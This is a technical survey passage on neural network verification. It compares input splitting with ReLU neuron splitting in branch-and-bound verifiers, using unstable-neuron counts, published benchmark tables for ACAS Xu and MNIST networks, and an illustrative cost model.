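The zero boundary of a deeper neuron bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron, so in principle it could fold back and forth many times and cross many small boxes. Some networks do this, such as Telgarsky's, which computes a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth using only 3n + 4 neurons. If the zero boundaries of real networks looked like that, narrowing the box would help little until it was narrower than a tooth.

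Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, show that random networks are far from this worst case. The boundaries between a network's linear regions consist of pieces of the neurons' zero boundaries. They show that the average area of these boundaries per unit of input volume is proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't grow exponentially with depth. Along a line segment, the average number of regions is proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons. Intuitively, a pre-activation with a moderate slope can't rise and fall across a large range many times, so each neuron adds roughly a constant number of crossings. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the sawtooth's weights and biases also removes most of its teeth.

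The theorem covers fully connected networks with one output and random weights and biases. It requires the weights to have a joint probability density, and the biases to have one given the weights, which rules out cases such as all biases being exactly zero. To get the simple proportional upper bound, Hanin and Rolnick also assume that:

- the weights and biases are independent
- the bias density has a maximum
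- the average size of the neurons' gradients stays below a constant

A similar lower bound holds for ReLU networks with the usual initialization. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) summarizes the two results as bounding the density above and below by constant multiples of the number of neurons.

These assumptions fit a freshly initialized network. Hanin and Rolnick think it is reasonable to expect the density conditions to hold during training too, but training adjusts weights and biases together, so there is no reason to expect the two to stay independent. The results are also averages over random networks, so they may not hold for a particular trained network.

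The proven constant is also very loose. The experiments used biases with a variance of $10^{-6}$, whose density peaks at about 400. The upper bound includes this peak as a factor, and the measured counts were far lower. At initialization on MNIST, the number of regions along a line was close to the number of neurons, and it stayed within a small factor of that number over 20 epochs of training. The proportionality is proven for random networks, but the estimate of its size in practice comes from measurement.

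Hanin and Rolnick also measured the Euclidean distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest boundary. For a network with N neurons, the average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for 192 neurons. A box of half-width e contains the ball of radius e around its centre, so a box around a typical point can avoid every boundary only if its half-width is smaller than this distance. Robustness questions on MNIST usually use a half-width of 0.05 or more, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. In an ordinarily trained network, some neurons are therefore truly unstable on nearly every such box.

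### From boundary area to a count of neurons

Boundary area is not yet a number of neurons, but the band argument converts one into the other. Suppose a neuron's zero boundary has area S inside a region of volume V and is nearly flat at the scale of the box. Let ν be the boundary's unit normal. A box touches the boundary when its centre lies in a band of thickness $2e\sum_i|\nu_i|$, so the boundary crosses a share of about

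$$\frac{2e \, S \sum_i |\nu_i|}{V}$$

of the possible boxes. The sum lies between 1, for a boundary facing along one input axis, and $\sqrt{n}$, for one facing diagonally with n inputs. Adding up over all neurons and using Hanin and Rolnick's result gives an average count proportional to e times the number of neurons. This is the same law as in the first layer, with an extra factor of at most 2.2 for five inputs and at most 28 for 784.

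The conversion slightly undercounts unstable neurons, because Hanin and Rolnick leave out places where a neuron changes state while every path from it to the output is switched off. These changes don't affect the output, but a verifier may still count the neuron as unstable.

Their analysis also implies a limit on the number of truly unstable neurons in very small boxes. With probability 1, no input lies on the zero boundaries of more than n neurons at once, where n is the number of inputs, just as three lines in a plane almost never meet at a single point. A sufficiently small box therefore contains at most n truly unstable neurons. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 5 inputs and 300 neurons, that would mean at most 5 unstable neurons and 32 activation patterns. The theory doesn't give the required width, which could well be too small to be practical. For an MNIST classifier, which has 784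 inputs, the limit is too high to be of much use.

The number of apparently unstable neurons should fall faster than this, at least with the linear relaxation. The error in a deep neuron's bounds comes from the gaps of the unstable neurons before it. Each gap is at most a quarter of that neuron's interval length, so it shrinks in proportion to e, as does the average number of earlier unstable neurons. The total error should therefore shrink roughly as $e^2$. Halving the width would then halve the number of truly unstable neurons and quarter the number of apparently unstable ones. This is a rough estimate for small boxes and assumes that the verifier rebuilds the relaxation on each box.

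Interval arithmetic doesn't get this benefit, because it makes errors even when every earlier neuron is stable. In a small example from Xiao and colleagues, one input x lies in [0, 1], and two neurons compute $x + 2$ and $-x + 2$. Both are always active and their sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic gives [3, 5]. A later neuron that subtracts 3.5 from this sum always has a pre-activation of 0.5, but its interval bounds are [−0.5, 1.5]. The error here is proportional to e itself. One cut at x = 0.5 raises the lower bound to 0 in both halves, but in general the neurons that only appear unstable under interval arithmetic disappear only about as fast as the truly unstable ones.

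### Counts at several widths

Most published counts of undecided neurons come from robustness verification, where the box is centred on an image and its half-width is the perturbation radius. The most useful counts are for the same network at several radii.

In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide such a series. They trained three MNIST architectures with four methods, always for a radius of 0.3, and verified each network at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images. M1 and M2 have about 0.16 and 0.17 million parameters, and M3 has 1.9 million. TRADES and Madry are two forms of adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images that an attack finds. ReLU Stable, from Xiao and colleagues, penalizes neurons whose bounds have opposite signs. NBC (neuron behavior consistency), Liu and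 colleagues' own method, penalizes changes in the neurons' activation between an image and a perturbed copy. Liu and colleagues report the share of stable neurons, and the table gives the share that stay undecided.

| Network and training | Unstable at 0.1 | Unstable at 0.2 | Unstable at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, TRADES | 28.0% | 65.2% | 93.8% |
| M1, Madry | 15.3% | 34.3% | 59.3% |
| M1, ReLU Stable | 32.0% | 74.8% | 97.6% |
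| M1, NBC | 15.3% | 35.5% | 52.2% |
| M2, TRADES | 30.6% | 72.3% | 97.1% |
| M2, Madry | 18.5% | 33.9% | 62.8% |
| M2, ReLU Stable | 34.1% | 79.5% | 98.6% |
| M2, NBC | 13.4% | 32.0% | 46.1% |
| M3, TRADES | 21.6% | 82.8% | 99.9% |
| M3, Madry | 30.7% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| M3, ReLU Stable | 51.6% | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| M3, NBC | 7.9% | 31.3% | 47.5% |

The share of unstable neurons falls roughly as the distance argument predicts. If the share were proportional to the box size, it would fall by a third from 0.3 to 0.2 and by half from 0.2 to 0.1. From 0.3 to 0.2, it falls by less than a third in nine of the twelve rows, most clearly where nearly every neuron is unstable at 0.3. From 0.2 to 0.1, it falls by more than half in ten of the twelve rows.

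The faster fall at small widths has at least two plausible causes. Apparently unstable neurons should disappear faster than truly unstable ones, and training for robustness may have pushed zero boundaries away from the images. The series contains only the verifier's counts and no exact ones, so the two effects can't be separated. Some of the instability at 0.3 must be real, though. Under Madry and ReLU Stable training, M3's share of 100% includes the first layer, where bounds are exact, so practically all of its first-layer neurons do change state at 0.3.

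Networks with similar shares of unstable neurons can have very different verification results. At a radius of 0.3, about half the neurons are unstable in both M1 and M3 trained with NBC, but α,β-CROWN proved 60.1% of the properties for M1 and none for M3. M3 is much larger, so it has many more unstable neurons, and the exponential worst case depends on their number.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) shows a sharper departure from proportionality. It plots the number of unstable ReLUs against the radius for three MNIST networks trained for robustness at 0.1. The count increased with the radius for all three, but for one convolutional network it jumped sharply as soon as the radius passed 0.102. Training had left many of that network's neurons with a zero boundary just outside the box used in training. A proportional law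 fitted to larger radii would therefore badly overestimate this network's count at 0.1.

An ablation in the same paper shows how box width affects the search, although it doesn't report how many neurons changed state. Tjeng and colleagues verified one convolutional network twice at radius 0.1. In the normal run, they computed the pre-activation bounds over the box around each image. In the other, they computed them over all valid images, with each pixel anywhere from 0 to 1, and imposed the radius only afterwards. They checked the same property in both runs, but the wide bounds raised the mean number of search nodes from 1.91 to 649.63 and the mean solving time from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds.

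### The same width with different bounds or training

Bounding methods differ mostly in the later layers. Xiao and colleagues compared three of them on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, trained and verified at a radius of 0.1. The table gives the average number of unstable ReLUs per test image. Improved interval arithmetic cancels terms that come through neurons known to be active, as in the $x + 2$ and $-x + 2$ example.

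| Bounding method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 61.14 | 188.44 | 69.96 | 319.5 |
| Improved interval arithmetic | 61.14 | 185.96 | 43.40 | 290.5 |
| Linear programming | 61.14 | 185.30 | 31.73 | 278.2 |

All three methods give the same count in the first layer, as expected. In the third layer, interval arithmetic gives more than twice as many unstable neurons as linear programming. The true third-layer number could be lower than the linear-programming count, which Xiao and colleagues label "exact", because those bounds still relax the earlier ReLUs. Over the whole network, the choice of method changes the count by only about 15%, because most unstable neurons are in the second layer, where interval arithmetic is nearly as good as linear programming. That percentage could be quite different in deeper networks, where errors build up over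 more layers.

Training changes the count much more. Xiao and colleagues started from plain adversarial training at 0.1 and added one measure at a time to the same architecture, which has 4,804 ReLUs:

- Adversarial training alone left 1,517.9 ReLUs unstable on average.
- A penalty on large weights ($\ell_1$ regularization) cut this to 505.3.
- Setting very small weights to zero barely changed it, at 502.7.
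- Removing ReLUs that were almost always active or almost always inactive on the training images gave 278.2.
- Adding the ReLU Stable penalty gave 101.0.

Over the full sequence, the number of undecided neurons fell fifteenfold at the same box width, while test accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.68%. The average solving time fell from 2,970 seconds to 0.49, though the first network had a longer time limit and was tested on only 100 images. Stability accounts for only part of the speedup, since networks with fewer nonzero weights also give the solver smaller linear programs. For example, the small-weight step nearly halved the solving time, from 21.99 to 11.71 seconds, with almost no change in the number of undecided neurons.

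Tjeng and colleagues found a similar effect across training methods. They compared two networks with the same 4,804-ReLU architecture. The one trained against a bound on the worst-case loss had 121 unstable ReLUs at radius 0.1 and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. The other, trained adversarially, had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with 48,064 ReLUs, ten times as many, had only 312 unstable ReLUs and took 46 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that solving time follows the number of ReLUs that the verifier can't prove stable, and the number of wrong labels it can't rule out, much more closely than the total number of ReLUs.

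Training also explains why some published counts barely depend on the radius. When Tjeng and colleagues verified that architecture at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, each time with a network trained for that radius, the counts were 121, 116, 151 and 173. The count rose by only 43% as the box became four times as wide, because each network had learned to keep its neurons stable over its own box. These results therefore don't show how the count changes when the box narrows for a single network.

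*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) shows that a much larger network can be easier to verify. With a limit of 2,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left half of the images undecided on an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs that wasn't trained to be easy to verify. It decided every image, in about two seconds each, on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs that was trained to be easy to verify, though that network classifies only 29% of images correctly. Tjeng and colleagues counted about 1,906 unstable ReLUs, or 1.8%, in a network with the same size, radius and type of training as the CIFAR-10 one.

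However, networks trained with the same method can have very different numbers of unstable ReLUs. At a radius of 0.3, Xiao and colleagues' ReLU Stable network had 101.5 unstable ReLUs out of 4,804, or about 2%. Liu and colleagues applied the same method to M2, a network of about the same size, and found 98.6% unstable. The bounding method can't explain this difference, because even plain interval arithmetic finds only about 105 unstable ReLUs on Xiao and colleagues' network. The difference probably comes from the rest of the training, since Xiao and colleagues combined their penalty with adversarial training, $\ell_1$ regularization and pruning. When Liu and colleagues combined ReLU Stable with NBC on M1, the unstable share at 0.3 fell from 97.6% to 28.5%, and test accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

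### From a radius around an image to the pieces of a cut box

A search turned up no counts of unstable ReLUs on boxes produced by cutting, for ACAS Xu or any other network. Such counts may exist, but for now the behavior on cut boxes has to be inferred from the radius series and the theory. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that input splits could considerably reduce the number of unstable ReLUs in each half, but they don't measure the reduction.

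The formula for first-layer neurons shows when the inference is safe. Suppose a verifier halves every input of a box with centre m and half-width e. Each piece has its centre at $m + (e/2)s$, where every $s_i$ is +1 or −1, and a first-layer neuron is unstable on that piece when

$$\left| a \cdot m + b + \frac{e}{2}\sum_i a_i s_i \right| < \frac{e}{2}\sum_i |a_i|$$

For a box of half the radius around the original centre, the condition is the same without the term $\frac{e}{2}\sum a_i s_i$. That term matters less as the number of inputs grows. With n equal weights and random signs, it is typically $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the right-hand side. For 784 inputs that is 3.6%, so nearly every piece has about as many undecided first-layer neurons as the half-radius box. For five inputs it is 45%, and the number can vary a lot from piece to piece.

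Halving the radius is a good stand-in for halving every input on MNIST, but no verifier can process that many pieces. A verifier can process all the pieces on ACAS Xu, but they differ too much for one central box to represent them. An average over many centres would be a better guide than a radius series around one centre, and the theory of boundary density describes that kind of average.

The position of the centre also matters for networks trained to be robust. Their training pushes zero boundaries away from the images, so a box around an image is likely to have fewer unstable neurons than a box of the same size elsewhere. The jump at 0.102 is a clear example. The position seems to matter less after ordinary training, since Hanin and Rolnick got similar results when they measured distances from real training or test images instead of random points. Julian and colleagues trained the ACAS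 Xu networks to reproduce a table of scores, so there is no obvious reason why the boundaries would lie away from particular centres.

For ACAS Xu, it is therefore reasonable to expect that once the boxes are narrow enough, halving the ranges of all five inputs will roughly halve the average number of truly unstable neurons per piece and reduce the number of apparently unstable ones by more. On a very wide box, such as one that lets both angles take any value, most neurons may be unstable, and the first few cuts could stabilize a much smaller share of them. How narrow a box must be before the number falls in proportion to its width is an open question for these networks. It would be easy to measure, since a verifier that recomputes its bounds after each input split already has l and u for every neuron and would only need to log how many intervals contain zero.

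## Number of boxes against number of neuron splits saved

Halving every side of a box with d inputs takes d levels of cuts, because each cut halves only one side. This produces $2^d$ smaller boxes, most of which have fewer unstable neurons than the original. With five inputs, the verifier has 32 boxes to check instead of one. If the number of unstable neurons per box also halves, splitting the input is well worthwhile for a box that started with 300 unstable neurons, but not for one that started with 4.

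### When a single cut pays for itself

To compare splitting the input into boxes with splitting neurons, we need to estimate the work required to verify a box with m unstable neurons. The usual worst-case estimate is $2^m$ subproblems, one for each activation pattern. Zhou and colleagues multiply this by the time it takes to bound one subproblem to get a worst-case running time. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the number of subproblems is often a good approximation to the total time, so a first comparison can ignore the time per subproblem.

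By this measure, a cut pays only if the two children together cost less than the parent. If the cut fixes $s_1$ neurons in one child and $s_2$ in the other, the condition is

$$2^{m-s_1} + 2^{m-s_2} < 2^m, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad 2^{-s_1} + 2^{-s_2} < 1$$

If a box with $m$ unstable neurons counts as $2^m$ subproblems, an input split reduces the total only when it fixes at least one neuron in each child and at least two in one of them. Fixing exactly one in each child leaves the total unchanged. If one child keeps all $m$ unstable neurons, the total rises however many neurons the split fixes in the other, because that child alone has as many subproblems as the parent. A neuron split that fixes only the chosen neuron also leaves the total unchanged, since $2 \times 2^{m-1} = 2^m$.

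The four-neuron example, with both inputs in [−1, 1], has 16 patterns before any split. The table gives the worst-case number of patterns, summed over all boxes, after different splits, always at the midpoint.

| Cuts | Boxes | Unstable neurons in each box | Summed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| $x_1$ once | 2 | 3 and 2 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| $x_2$ once | 2 | 4 and 4 | 16 + 16 = 32 |
| Both inputs once | 4 | 3, 2, 2 and 1 | 8 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 18 |
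| Both inputs twice | 16 | four boxes with 2, seven with 1, five with 0 | 16 + 14 + 5 = 35 |

The first cut of $x_1$ reduces the total computation. Further cuts keep lowering the average number of unstable neurons per box, but the total computation goes up. Cutting $x_2$ doubles the computation because it stabilizes no neurons. The plan that takes the least computation here is one cut of $x_1$ followed by neuron splits.

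Splitting $z_3$ produces fewer subproblems than even that plan if the verifier makes full use of the split constraint. When $z_3$ is inactive, only $z_1$ stays undecided, which gives 2 subproblems. When $z_3$ is active, the other three neurons all stay undecided, which gives 8. The total is 10, compared with 12 for the best cut.

### A rough model of how many cuts to make

The following model is a toy for illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose that all d inputs matter equally and that halving all d sides halves the number of unstable neurons, as the proportional law for narrow boxes suggests. A box that starts with $m_0$ unstable neurons then has

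$$m = m_0 \cdot 2^{-k/d}$$

of them left after k levels of cuts. There are $2^k$ such boxes and each costs $2^m$, so the total is $2^{k+m}$, and the verifier should make k + m as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

$$1 - \frac{\ln 2}{d}\, m = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad m = \frac{d}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,d$$

One more level of cuts leaves each box with about $m \ln 2 / d$ fewer unstable neurons. In the worst case, cutting the input is better than splitting neurons until this number drops below one, and then the verifier should switch.

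The table gives the best plan for a box with 300 unstable neurons, the number of ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network. The last column is k + m, the base-2 logarithm of the total work.

| Inputs d | Levels of cuts | Neurons left per box | k + m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| 10 | 44 | 14 | 58 |
| 25 | 76 | 36 | 112 |
| 100 | 106 | 144 | 250 |
| 784 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Under the model, the best strategy for ACAS Xu is to make about 27 levels of input cuts, or between five and six per input, and then split the last 7 or so unstable neurons. This reduces the worst case from $2^{300}$ subproblems to about $2^{34}$. For an MNIST image, the best strategy is to make no input cuts, because the first would stabilize only about 0.27 neurons in each half.

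With 300 unstable neurons, cutting the input helps only if there are fewer than about 208 inputs. With 784 inputs, the first cut helps only if the box has more than about 1,131 unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues' MNIST network exceeded that threshold, with about 1,518 unstable ReLUs after plain adversarial training. Under the model, 333 levels of cuts would be optimal for this network, but they would lower the exponent only from 1,518 to 1,464, too small a reduction to be useful.

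If cutting pays at all, the minimum total cost works out to

$$\left( \frac{e \ln 2 \cdot m_0}{d} \right)^d$$

The best plan's work grows as the d-th power of the number of unstable neurons, where d is the number of inputs, whereas the work of splitting neurons alone grows exponentially. With five inputs, doubling the number of unstable neurons multiplies the best plan's work by 32. Because d is the exponent, the plan gets worse quickly as inputs are added.

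The condition is stricter for a verifier that always halves every side of a box before rechecking which neurons are unstable. A full round of halving adds d levels of splits and stabilizes half of the m unstable neurons in each box, so it reduces the total number of splits only if m is greater than 2d. This means more than 10 unstable neurons for ACAS Xu and more than 1,568 for MNIST.

### What the model ignores

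The model's biggest omission is pruning. A verifier discards a box as soon as the lower bound on the output is positive, which can happen while many neurons are still unstable. In the ACAS Xu experiment by Zhou and colleagues, unmodified α,β-CROWN, which used only input splits, produced 7.2 million subproblems, or about 52,000 for each of the 138 properties it verified. The model's worst case is about 18 billion per property, roughly 350,000 times as many.

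A balanced search tree with 52,000 subproblems is about 15 levels deep, or three cuts per input. By the proportional law, a box at that depth would still have about 38 of the 300 neurons unstable. So the verifier probably proved most of its boxes without having to resolve dozens of unstable neurons. This inference is rough because nobody seems to have measured the law on ACAS Xu boxes, and the average is taken over properties that differ widely.

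Pruning also changes how useful a cut is. Cutting $x_2$ in the four-neuron example shrinks relaxation gaps, which alone can be enough to finish a proof, even though the cut only adds work in the worst-case count.

The price of $2^m$ is also too high when there are many more neurons than inputs, because most patterns then can't occur. The zero boundaries of m first-layer neurons are flat surfaces, and m flat surfaces divide a d-dimensional space into at most

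$$\binom{m}{0} + \binom{m}{1} + \dots + \binom{m}{d}$$

regions. Four lines in a plane make at most 11 regions, so at least 5 of the 16 patterns in the four-neuron example have no area. With 300 neurons in a single layer and five inputs, the limit is about 20 billion instead of $2 \times 10^{90}$. That is close to the model's 18 billion for the best mix of cuts and neuron splits, and both numbers grow as the fifth power of the number of neurons. A neuron-splitting verifier gets this benefit only if it notices when its constraints contradict each other. ACAS Xu networks have six layers, so their limit is different.

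Cutting helps less when the number of unstable neurons, m, varies between boxes. The work per box grows exponentially with m, so a few boxes with many unstable neurons can dominate the total. After one cut of each input in the four-neuron example, the boxes average 2 unstable neurons. If every box had exactly 2, the total work would be 4 × 4 = 16, but it is actually 18. A real search can offset this by cutting only the difficult boxes further.

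The inputs of a real network don't matter equally. If most of the network's response comes from two of its five inputs, splitting those two gives most of the benefit, and d is effectively closer to 2 than to 5. Inputs that are constant over the box don't count toward d. For example, a property that lets only five pixels of an MNIST image change is a five-dimensional problem, even though the image has 784 pixels.

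The model also assumes that every subproblem takes the same time. In practice, *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that computing bounds faster can prove more properties with the same splitting rule. The paper's tool, Scepter, generates code specialized to one network and reuses it for every box. The test used input splits to prove Lyapunov stability, a guarantee that a controlled system settles back to its resting state, for a neural quadrotor controller. Scepter and the general library auto_LiRPA used the same splitting procedure, search settings and bounding method. They differed only in speed, and the faster Scepter proved properties that auto_LiRPA left unresolved.

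Adding up the work for each box assumes that nothing the verifier learns on one box helps on another. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) drops this assumption by reusing conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that the verifier has already ruled out. A conflict that holds on a box also holds on every piece of it, so the verifier can pass its conflicts on each time it cuts a box, and they accumulate. Extra boxes therefore take less work than the model predicts, by an amount that depends on how many conflicts the search finds.

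### What cutting can't remove

A neuron with pre-activation y − x on the unit square has the diagonal y = x as its zero boundary. Halving each side of the square k times gives $4^k$ squares with sides of length $2^{-k}$. On the square in column i and row j, the pre-activation lies between $(j - i - 1)/2^k$ and $(j - i + 1)/2^k$. Zero lies strictly inside this interval only if i = j, so the neuron is undecided on exactly the $2^k$ diagonal squares.

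| Halvings of each side | Squares | Undecided squares | Share undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 0.1% |

The share of undecided squares halves with each round, in line with the proportional law, but their number doubles. A verifier needs to split only the undecided squares. Each one yields two decided and two undecided quarters, so there are $3 \times 2^k - 2$ squares after k rounds. This is far fewer than $4^k$, but it still roughly doubles each round. Splitting the neuron instead takes only two subproblems.

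With $d$ inputs, each round of halvings multiplies the number of boxes that a tilted boundary crosses by about $2^{d-1}$, or 16 for five inputs, so this number grows faster when there are more inputs.

The verifier doesn't have to decide the neuron everywhere if the relaxation gap is small enough. After $k$ halvings of each side, the gap on a diagonal square is $1/2^{k+1}$. Suppose the required property holds by a margin of 0.01 along the whole diagonal, and the neuron's gap enters the output bound with weight 1. Six halvings bring the gap below 0.01, to about 0.008. By then, a verifier that cuts only undecided squares has made 190 pieces. If the margin were 0.1, three halvings and 22 pieces would be enough. Small margins therefore favour neuron splits, at least for a neuron like this one.

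A mixed search should therefore end with neuron splits. Early cuts on a wide box can fix several neurons in each child. Small boxes have only a few unstable neurons left, and most of these are truly unstable. Another cut leaves most of them undecided in at least one half, but a neuron split settles the chosen neuron in both branches.

Splitting neurons before cutting the input would waste splits. If a verifier splits on $z_1$ at the start of the four-neuron example, the split covers the whole square, although one cut of $x_1$ makes $z_1$ active in the right half. After the cut, only the boxes where $z_1$ is still undecided need that split. Venus, the verifier by Botoeva and colleagues, cuts the input first and has a rule for when to stop cutting.

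### Experiments with few inputs

The model predicts that cuts should help a lot on ACAS Xu, and the main experiment at first appears to support this. Bunel and colleagues gave each method two hours on each of 188 ACAS Xu properties. Reluplex, which splits on neurons, solved 149 (79.26%). BaBSB, which cuts the box, solved 185 (98.40%) within the first hour. BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate about a hundred times faster.

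But most of that lead comes from how BaBSB chooses which input to cut, rather than from splitting inputs instead of neurons. BaBSB and BaB cut the box and compute bounds in the same way, and differ only in this choice. BaBSB estimates the output bound after each possible cut and picks the cut with the best estimate, while BaB always cuts the longest side. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB's rule reduced the number of subproblems about tenfold. In the earlier comparison, BaB did only slightly better or worse than reluBaB, which uses equally tight bounds but splits on neurons.

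Reluplex's bounds are much looser than those of the other three methods. For an unstable neuron, Reluplex limits the output to at most u, while the triangle relaxation limits it with a slanted line that falls to 0 at z = l. Reluplex averaged about 0.30 seconds per subproblem and BaBSB 1.81, so Reluplex could visit about 24,000 subproblems in two hours and BaBSB only about 2,000 in one hour. BaBSB still solved more properties, with a search roughly ten levels deep, or about two cuts per input.

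reluBaB keeps up with BaB because its search never gets near the worst case of $2^{300}$ patterns. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting 10% of the ReLUs was enough, which here would mean about 30 splits and $2^{30}$ patterns, in the same range as the model's $2^{34}$ for the best mix. An estimate of $2^m$ ignores that splitting one neuron can fix others, so it greatly overstates the work that neuron splits require. It is probably most misleading for small input dimensions, where few patterns can occur.

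A more recent set of ACAS Xu results, collected by Zhou and colleagues, also shows no clear winner. Unmodified α,β-CROWN, with input splits, verified 138 properties in 281 seconds, and nnenum verified 139 in 213 seconds. nnenum follows sets of inputs through the network and divides a set whenever a neuron can be active for part of it and inactive for the rest, so it in effect splits on neurons while keeping the exact constraints. The comparison is loose because the nnenum figures come from the 2021 competition report, and the two programs ran on different hardware and differ in bounding method and much else. Still, a verifier that uses its neuron constraints well can evidently match one that splits the five-dimensional input.

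On small control problems, verifiers can now process a very large number of boxes. For one quadrotor property, Zhou and colleagues' verifier searched about 1.1 billion subproblems in 22 hours, using input splits and clipping to shrink the boxes. Without clipping, the same verifier timed out after three days. A billion is about $2^{30}$, so the practical limit is roughly 30 levels for a search that prunes nothing until the last level. In the table above, only the plan for two inputs is safely within that limit. Splitting a box with ten inputs works only if pruning removes most of the tree.

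A verifier can also choose where to cut. *Closing the Loop* verifies systems in which a neural controller acts on a physical state over many time steps, and it compares two methods, each limited to 96 subproblems. One cut only the box of initial states, which is ordinary input splitting, and the other could also cut the states at later time steps. The second method's final set of reachable states had 1.4 times less volume on a unicycle model with four state variables and 1.7 times less on a spacecraft-like attitude control problem with six, but it took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. Neither method splits neurons, so the test doesn't directly compare input splitting with neuron splitting, but it suggests that a box is less useful when the cut is far from where the bounds are loose.

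### Experiments with many inputs

Bunel and colleagues built the PCAMNIST set to see how the difficulty of verification changes with the shape of the network. The basic network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 hidden units, and they varied one property at a time. They tested networks with 5, 10, 25, 100, 500 and 784 inputs.

In the model, with about 100 ReLUs, splitting the input stops being worthwhile at about 69 inputs. Input-splitting methods should therefore do well at 5, 10 and 25 inputs and fall behind at 100 and above. In the experiment, problems got harder with more inputs for almost every method, and the curves had similar shapes. Bunel and colleagues take this as a sign that hard properties are inherently hard, not just hard for one solver. They also warn against generalizing from 27 networks.

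Neuron splitting also slows down as inputs are added, even though the number of neurons stays the same. This may be partly because more inputs allow more activation patterns. With five inputs, 25 first-layer neurons have at most 68,406 patterns, while with 25 or more inputs, all $2^{25}$ patterns, about 34 million, can occur. Extra inputs therefore make neuron splitting harder until there are as many inputs as first-layer neurons. This weakens the model's prediction of a sharp change at one particular dimension, and the experiment shows no sign of one.

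The convolutional MNIST networks are a much harder test, with 784 inputs and 1,226 or 4,804 ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues first ran every method for 100 seconds on simple properties, defined as those MIPplanet could solve in that time. MIPplanet encodes each unstable ReLU as a yes-or-no variable and uses Gurobi for the search. BaBSB solved some of the properties but did much worse than MIPplanet, while BaBSR, which splits on neurons, did better.

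But four other neuron-splitting methods (reluBaB, Planet, Reluplex and Neurify) solved none of the simple properties, so the cutting method did better than all four. The experiment shows only that the best neuron-splitting method beats the best cutting method at 784 inputs.

Cuts do badly here for at least two reasons besides the $2^d$ boxes. First, BaBSB needs two estimates for each input before every cut, which is 1,568 for an MNIST image, while BaBSR can score all the neurons in one backward pass. Second, each first-layer neuron of the larger network takes input from only a 4-by-4 window of pixels, and the windows start two pixels apart. One pixel falls in at most four windows, with 16 neurons each, so cutting it changes the bounds of at most 64 of the 3,136 first-layer neurons. In an ACAS Xu network, every cut can change the bounds of all 50 first-layer neurons.

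Later papers mostly treat the matter as settled. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that input splitting works well with few inputs and loses efficiency as the input space grows, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls the exponential growth in subproblems intractable for images. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) states that ReLU splits are more effective on large networks. These statements are not fully independent, because the 2019 and 2025 papers both cite Bunel and colleagues for the advantage of neuron splits, as does *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*.

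Current practice also chooses between the two kinds of split by input dimension. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues split the input for ACAS Xu, for control problems and for a benchmark of networks that replace parts of computer systems, and split ReLUs for image classifiers. The activation function also matters. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that input splitting works with any activation function. With smooth ones such as the sigmoid, fixing a neuron to part of its range doesn't make it linear, so neuron splits alone no longer guarantee that the search finishes.

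A direct comparison would be most useful for input sizes between those of ACAS Xu and MNIST. Under the model, whether cutting the input helps in this range depends on the number of unstable neurons as well as the number of inputs. A box with 50 inputs should still benefit from some cuts if it has 300 unstable neurons, but not if it has 60. PCAMNIST has four settings in this range (10, 25, 100 and 500 inputs), but the published plots compare solving times and don't show how many neurons were unstable.

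## Choosing the cut and deciding when to switch to neuron splits

A search that starts with input splits and ends with neuron splits needs rules for choosing which input dimension to cut next and when to switch to neuron splits. Both rules can use the number of stable neurons, which a verifier can count from the pre-activation bounds it already computes. The verifier Venus uses this number for both, while other verifiers use the number of inputs or a time limit.

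### Picking the dimension that fixes the most neurons

Botoeva and colleagues based Venus on the stability ratio of a box, the number of stable neurons divided by the total number of ReLU neurons. To choose a cut, Venus halves the box along each input dimension in turn, computes the pre-activation bounds in both halves, and averages the two stability ratios. It then cuts the dimension with the highest average.

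In the four-neuron example, with both inputs in [−1, 1], every neuron is unstable at the start, so the stability ratio is 0. Cutting $x_1$ leaves three unstable neurons in the right half and two in the left, which gives ratios of 0.25 and 0.5 and an average of 0.375. Cutting $x_2$ stabilizes no neurons, so its average is 0. Venus therefore cuts $x_1$.

Venus chooses the cut that fixes the most neurons on average across the two halves, which can favor an uneven cut. Suppose one cut fixes ten neurons in one half and none in the other, while another fixes four in each half. The averages are 5 and 4, so Venus chooses the first. In the worst case, the first cut leaves all $2^m$ patterns in one half, while the second leaves $2 \times 2^{m-4}$ in total, an eighth of the original number. Maximizing the average minimizes the product of the two pattern counts, but the worst-case work depends on their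 sum. The two criteria agree when the halves are about equally hard.

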